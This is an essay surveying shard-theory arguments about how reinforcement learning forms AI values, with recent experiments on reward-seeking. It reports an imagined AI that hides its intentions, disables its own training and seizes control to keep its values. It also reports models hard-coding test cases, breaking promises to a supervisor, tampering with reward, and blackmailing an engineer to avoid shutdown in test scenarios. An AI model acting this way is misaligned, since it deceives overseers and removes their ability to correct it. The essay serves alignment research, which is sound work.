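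Wentworth had found these problems by asking what would happen if the AI pursued whatever generated its reward. Turner rejected that question but accepted the similar question of whether the developers are directly rewarding the behaviour they want. Asking this is enough to reveal the missing reward for production, so developers can still spot such mistakes if they accept Turner's thesis.

### Lotteries and harder tasks

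Next, the developers try to make the AI want more diamonds and not just some. They let it choose between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, then penalise the first choice and reward the second. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, but an AI that cared less about each extra diamond might still prefer the certain two. If it valued diamonds at the square root of their number, for example, the certain two would be worth 1.41 to it and the gamble only 1.12. The training therefore favours influences that value every diamond equally.

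It would also favour a simple taste for gambling. To rule this out, the developers would need to include some gambles that the AI should refuse, such as a 50% chance of three diamonds, which is worth only 1.5 diamonds on average. Turner acknowledged that the lotteries might also make the AI care somewhat more about reward.

The AI then moves on to harder tasks, including chess and real mazes, each of which ends with a diamond and a reward. Turner expected the AI to develop many other values, including a liking for games, a weak desire for human approval and a desire for power, which is useful in many tasks. But because a diamond is present at every reward, he expected the diamond shard to grow the most and become active almost everywhere.

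Soares doubted that the diamond proposal would produce a generally intelligent AI. He argued that training only on diamonds would yield a robot that walks to diamonds, while training that demanded real thinking would reward other goals, such as understanding the world. Turner replied that his tasks do demand thinking, and that reinforcement learning could combine skills learned from different people into abilities better than any one person's. He had no objection to an AI that also valued understanding. Developers have since built very capable systems in much the same way, training them first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning, so only Soares's concern about other goals still matters.

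Another reader asked why the diamond shard would stay involved in tasks that have little to do with diamonds. The reader represented the policy like this:

f(o) = softmax(Σᵢ aᵢ(o) · fᵢ(o))

Here o is what the AI observes, aᵢ(o) is how active shard i is in that situation, and fᵢ(o) is its set of bids for the possible actions. The softmax function turns the total bids into probabilities. Training can get the AI to solve a maze either by teaching the diamond shard to solve mazes or by building a separate maze-solving shard and making the diamond shard less active. If the second happens often enough, the diamond shard loses its influence.

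Turner replied that the question was how often this would happen, and that people don't lose their important values whenever they take up a new hobby. He also argued that the diamond shard would have "job security", because once it reliably earns reward, competing concepts get little reinforcement, as with the blue cup that appeared late in the juice example. But the same effect can also hold back the diamond shard. If a maze-solving shard alone makes the right move 98% likely, the update from rewarding that move is less than a twentieth of what it would be at 50%, so it barely strengthens the diamond shard.

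### Does early training last?

The plan depends on forming the diamond shard first. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If it is high, interventions early in training can have a large effect on the final model.

One reader questioned whether the order of training would still matter in very large networks. As networks grow, each update moves the parameters a smaller distance, and over small distances the effect of an update is nearly linear. Linear effects add up to the same total in any order. The reader acknowledged that developers also use more data for larger networks, which might make the order matter again. But Turner assumes that after good pretraining, the network won't need much more data.

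The same reader doubted that training would build on the diamond shard in particular, since each update strengthens everything in the network that contributed to the rewarded action. A large network might retain many possible explanations of its rewards instead of narrowing down to an early one. It also seemed too good to be true to this reader that the quirks of neural network training would be exactly what alignment needs.

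Turner answered that being too good to be true is not a reason for something to fail, and that effective learning algorithms might well have properties we want, as some people's do. This doesn't address the argument about large networks, but his other reply partly does. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the AI's current policy determines what it tries, and therefore what it gets rewarded for. An AI that has learned to avoid sapphires will rarely find out what happens when it approaches one. Early learning can therefore affect later learning even if each update is small. But this preserves the AI's behaviour and not necessarily the reason for it, because an AI that collects diamonds for how they look would generate much the same experience as one that values diamonds themselves.

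Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training, which supports Turner's general idea. It remains uncertain whether a very large network would keep its early preferences through a long series of unrelated tasks.

### When the AI starts to examine itself

In the story, the AI keeps learning to predict its surroundings, which now depend partly on its own decisions. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they'll walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any. Similarly, the AI has to learn which of its values are active in which situations, and eventually how training changes them.

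By this point, the AI can predict that some kinds of further training would make it care less about diamonds. It would then make fewer of them, so its present values give it a reason to avoid that training. In the scenario in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI tests updates on copies of itself, restores earlier versions when its values drift, and secretly sets its own learning rate to zero. It hides its intentions until it can take over the world's server farms, then kills its potential competitors.

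This argument explains why an AI that already cares mainly about diamonds would try to keep caring about them. It would apply equally to an AI that cared mainly about things that look like diamonds. From this stage on, the AI protects whatever values earlier training produced, including those that resulted from the developers' mistakes.

Turner was himself unsure how well the protection would work. He had sometimes opened a web page after telling himself that doing so would change his values in a way he didn't want, and an AI might give in to temptation too. Some changes might also be hard to detect. For instance, an update could leave the AI seeking diamonds in every test but not when it sees a red object. He also didn't know what would happen to a value such as being near diamonds if the AI discovered that it was running on a server farm rather than inside a robot.

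Soares worried more deeply that the outcome of reflection depends on how an agent resolves conflicts between its values. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about the people in front of them. Reflection also doesn't always favor the stronger feeling. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it may decide on reflection to heed the unease.

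Turner replied that an AI that bases its decisions mainly on diamonds would reject any new set of values that led to fewer of them. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the diamond shard is strong and that it influences the AI's reasoning about itself. Another reader questioned the second assumption. A person who wants ice cream whenever they see it may still treat the urge as something to plan around, and the AI might treat its urge for diamonds the same way. The values most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, could have more influence. Turner accepted that a shard has to be active during reflection to survive it, and agreed that this part of the plan needed more serious work.

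### The values handshake

By the end of the story, the AI has several values related to diamonds, along with interests in power, reward, games and human approval. These values can conflict. The AI might stop to look at some nearby diamonds and miss its only chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. A rule to collect the distant diamonds first would serve both values, because the AI could still look at the nearby ones later.

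Turner calls the agreement on such rules a "values handshake". The AI rewrites itself so that its strongest values no longer undermine each other, and ends up with a single stable utility function for every situation. Because the influences that pushed most strongly toward diamonds have controlled its behavior for most of training, he expects that function to produce a lot of diamonds.

The story does little to explain how simple reflexes become values that can negotiate. One reader complained that shard theory reproduces, inside the agent's head, the old mystery of how a collection of crude habits becomes a rational agent. Turner thought the gap was smaller than that but still substantial.

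The example of the 100 diamonds is also an easy case, because both values can get what they want. Values that compete for the same material are harder to reconcile. Suppose the merged utility function gives each diamond a weight of 0.6 and each staple a weight of 0.4, and a kilogram of material can make either one diamond or two staples. A kilogram is then worth 0.6 as a diamond and 0.8 as staples, so the AI makes only staples, even though it values each diamond more. A diamond shard that foresaw this would refuse the deal and might hold out for a fixed share of the material. The number of diamonds therefore depends on how the values bargain as well as how strong they are.

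Soares predicted that the merged values would fill the universe with something other than diamonds. Turner couldn't see why the diamond shard would agree to that. He expected the values to trade, with some comets perhaps made into diamonds and others into staples. He thought that including more values in the bargain made it more likely that at least one of them would be right, and he would rather be sure of a tenth of the reachable universe than have a 20% chance of all of it. Wentworth answered that if every value is a slightly wrong copy of the intended one, they will probably all go wrong in the same situations. Turner's reply to Soares works if the diamond shard has the right concept and enough influence to refuse a bad deal, both of which the earlier stages were supposed to secure.

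## Can alignment plans rely on this picture?

The diamond proposal describes one imagined AI's training. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, asked what any plan of this kind would need to work. For *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), he and David Udell wrote a sample plan and looked for ways it could fail. In their plan, developers would first study present-day reinforcement learning systems to learn which rewards produce which tendencies. They would then use this knowledge to give a powerful model shards for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people modify it. Finally, they would scale the model up to superintelligence and let its values settle.

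Kwa accepted that the reward would no longer have to express everything developers want, but he thought developers would face three other tasks instead. They would need a reliable map from reward schedules to shards, a description of the tendencies they want, and a predictable way for those tendencies to develop into stable values as the AI becomes more capable. He wasn't sure these tasks would be easier than outer and inner alignment.

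Agents with different shards can behave identically throughout training and differ afterwards. For example, one agent might value diamonds and another might value things that look like diamonds. Rewards for behaviour can't distinguish between these agents, so Kwa thought developers would also need to look inside the network or give feedback on how the AI reaches its decisions.

Kwa was most doubtful about the step from tendencies to stable values. Shard theory's main source of hope is that human rewards produce human values fairly reliably. But Kwa traced his own concern for animals to its status in his culture, to abstract thinking about suffering, and to a month as a vegan that changed which of his intuitions he trusted. This doesn't look much like one shard outbidding another. If an AI's values develop in a similar way, knowing that its early shards are good won't help much in predicting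 its final values. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* avoids part of this problem by proposing only to give a language model one good value and leave the rest of the alignment problem to researchers who work with that model.

Turner replied that outer and inner alignment turn one hard problem into two extremely hard ones, because both go against the way minds tend to form values. Kwa then limited his comparison to people who think the division into outer and inner alignment is sound. The exchange settles little about shard theory's own tasks, because a worse alternative doesn't make them easier.

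### Choices the theory leaves open

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) lists decisions that developers would have to make without much guidance from the theory. They must choose whom the AI learns to help, how to reward it in moral dilemmas, and how quickly to make its training harder. The pace matters because someone who learns chess only by playing the powerful engine Stockfish, with a reward for each captured piece, will learn to grab pieces rather than to win. It also matters when the AI starts protecting its values, because it will lock in simple goals if it starts too early and may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward if it starts too late.

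Turner answered that he had raised many of these questions himself. He also thought it "quite plausible" that value formation is robust enough for the obvious training setups to work. The critic asked how anyone would learn that. Turner replied that an approach can work before anyone has good reason to be confident in it.

He is right about that, but a developer deciding whether to train a dangerous system needs grounds for confidence. The critic added that any method is robust only to some range of choices. If a plan involves ten independent choices, each with a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that all ten are harmless is about 35%. That chance is higher if the choices tend to be harmless together, but someone would have to show that they do.

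A supporter of shard theory thought that almost any human-friendly values would be good enough, and that developers could usually work out the details as they went along. Developers can only do this if they notice their mistakes in time, but in Turner's diamond story, the AI hides its intentions once it starts protecting its values.

### Does broader training favour reward?

In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), an appraisal of the theory, Lawrence Chan (who posts as LawrenceC) questioned whether agents would stay indifferent to reward. A robot that has learned only to collect trash might care about trash or about reward, and it would behave the same way in either case. If its developers also train it to cook, play chess and write code, trash no longer predicts most of its rewards. As the number of tasks grows, fewer things predict reward across all of them, so Chan expected training to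 favour agents that represent reward itself and pursue it.

Turner distrusts arguments that infer what an agent wants directly from what training selects. Training strengthens whatever accompanied reward, regardless of how the agent would behave in situations outside training. A robot with separate motives for trash, cooking and chess could have the same training record as a robot that only wants reward.

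Turner also repeated his point that training can't reinforce the use of a high-reward glitch that the agent never finds. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the research group Geodesic uses a mathematical model to make a related point, that the solution an AI learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first.

Even so, Turner did not rule out Chan's conclusion. He gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents would decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. Byrnes added that programmers also do some selecting, because they will change a training setup when they see it producing agents that exploit the reward.

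*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) brings both sides into one framework. It is a conceptual model and reports no experiment. It treats an AI as a collection of patterns that influence its actions, and a pattern gains influence when the actions it favours lead to reward. Three kinds of AI could then do equally well in training:

- A reward-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to it.
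- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as a world full of paperclips, and collects reward so that training leaves it in place.
- A patchwork has many motives, each suited to certain situations, which together earn as much reward as possible.

The patchwork of motives is closest to shard theory. It does worst on unfamiliar tasks because it doesn't yet include a suitable one. If the AI can already tell what would earn reward on those tasks, training strengthens the more general motive. But a patchwork may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

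The behavioral selection model also complicates Byrnes's point. Developers can test for reward-seekers by offering a high reward for bad behaviour, but a schemer has a reason to pass such tests. The model's author acknowledged that it helps little if learning is strongly path dependent, and wrote in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) that it leaves out the effects of reflection. The diamond plan depends heavily on path dependence and reflection, so we can't use the model to judge whether that plan would work.

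### A race between two habits

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns Chan's argument into a mathematical model in which an AI can approach each task by reasoning about reward or by working on the task directly. Each approach improves faster the more the AI uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks.

A simpler calculation shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose an AI thinks about its grader, the process that scores its work, in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. Training adjusts how often the AI thinks about the grader and how good its direct approach is. If we measure both on a log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)), the average policy-gradient updates from one task are proportional to:

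Thinking about the grader: 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 0.002

Skill at the direct approach: 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24

The direct skill improves about 120 times as fast as the habit of thinking about the grader, so it will catch up long before the habit becomes common. Suppose instead that there are 100 tasks, and that the habit carries over completely between them while direct skills don't carry over at all. The habit's rate rises to about 0.2, while the rate for each direct skill stays at 0.24. The habit now has a good chance of spreading before the direct skills make it unnecessary.

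In the full model, too, more varied training can make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start, provided that reward-seeking has an early advantage on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as direct skills do. A reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over widely and has nothing to do with reward, so varied training might produce general competence without leading models to think much about graders. The author proposed testing the model by giving language models a known advantage from reward-seeking and then training them on different numbers of tasks. Without such tests, the model is a precise version of Chan's argument whose assumptions might be false.

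### Language models already know about reward

In 2022, Turner argued that agents would rarely come to care mainly about reward, because their main values would form early in reinforcement learning, before they knew what reward was, much as people's do. He withdrew this argument in December 2025 because language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. He also worried that models might imitate the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI, and he now thought it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward.

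The withdrawn argument never fit the diamond plan well, because that plan also starts with pretraining, and the AI could learn about reward from the same text that teaches it about diamonds. Turner had told Wentworth that the AI wouldn't have seen anyone hand out rewards at that stage, but it could have read about people doing so.

In the toy policy for diamonds, a feature that is active whenever the AI correctly expects a reward would gain weight from both real diamonds and rewarded fakes, just as "looks like a diamond" did. The plan does give diamonds a head start, because the AI first imitates people who want them, but nobody has measured how much this would help.

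Turner did not take the cheating seen in recent models as evidence against his 2022 prediction, because he judged that almost all of it was specification gaming rather than reward optimization. People call both "reward hacking". An AI that optimizes reward tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. An AI that games a specification might hard-code the expected answers to known tests, whether or not it cares about reward.

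Turner cited a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that models of that period had little tendency to tamper with their reward. It doesn't show whether a model chose its ordinary actions because they would score well, and Turner acknowledged that nobody knew how to test this reliably. Even a model that writes about wanting high reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

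Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer, and he made two falsifiable predictions. The first would be disproved by a system that has had only standard training and, across varied tasks, prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward in more than 70% of cases. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by deceiving whatever assigns it. Disproving the second would also require evidence that the behaviour didn't simply come from reading about misbehaving AIs. These conditions are stricter than Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which doesn't mention tampering, so a model could meet that definition without disproving either prediction.

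### Following the grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found a way to measure part of what had been missing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. To change those beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of a model on separate sets of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader favours some behaviour and the users or developers favour the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the users or developers. The preferences must conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

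They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
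| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed much less.

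These results don't contradict Turner's predictions, because the tests didn't involve tampering. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how hard this is to determine, because the model it examines speculates at such length about what the testers want that its reasoning fits almost any motive. But either way, if a model keeps its promises only when it expects the grader to approve, a developer can't rely on it when no grader is present.

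Shard theory can explain some of this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking may be strong in coding tasks and weak in ordinary chat, which is how a shard that formed around grading would behave. In the discussion in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argues that constant reward-seeking poorly explains how the same models act in everyday use, while the other sees growing evidence that models do seek reward. If the first side is right, this fits shard theory's account of how values form but is a difficulty for alignment plans, which need other shards to control the AI's behaviour during training.

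### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Turner's view that reward changes how an agent thinks, not just what it does, led to an experiment with Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz. For *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They told it to pass the tests even if this meant writing a special case for the wrong one. It wrote such a special case 28% of the time.

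The researchers then collected 146 honest solutions, removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts, and trained the model on these examples. Afterwards, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, it cheated less often.

A possible explanation is in the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%, so the training reinforced a preoccupation with tests along with the honest answers. This training is much like giving a reward of 1 to honest solutions and 0 to the rest, except that the prompt changes before the update. The diamond plan could have the same problem, because a jeweller can check that the robot approached a real diamond but not why it did.

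Turner called Azarbal and colleagues' result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. A reader replied that it supports a narrower claim, that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely. Such training needn't strengthen the internal computations that produced the reasoning, as Turner had acknowledged in a 2022 correction to his essay. Training on the answers alone would show how much the reasoning contributed, but the researchers hadn't done this.

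The effect also varied between models. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which already cheated often. In every model the researchers tried, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. They doubted that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the effect of including reasons in training on a larger scale. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

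Conversations in which Claude advised a user facing the dilemma worked just as well as that larger set, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better on a broader alignment assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This fits Turner's suspicion that training text about AIs affects how a model behaves.

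Kutasov and colleagues didn't design their experiments to test shard theory, and their results are mixed evidence for it. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one might expect if some of its good behaviour depended on context. But the advice conversations changed its behaviour in situations that looked very different. Shard theory is compatible with this if the same ethical reasoning is active in both settings, but it doesn't predict how widely a lesson will generalise.

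The researchers had to try many versions of the training data to find out what worked. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. So even when a method works well, the result can depend on a choice whose importance no one would have predicted from shard theory or Turner's claim about reward.
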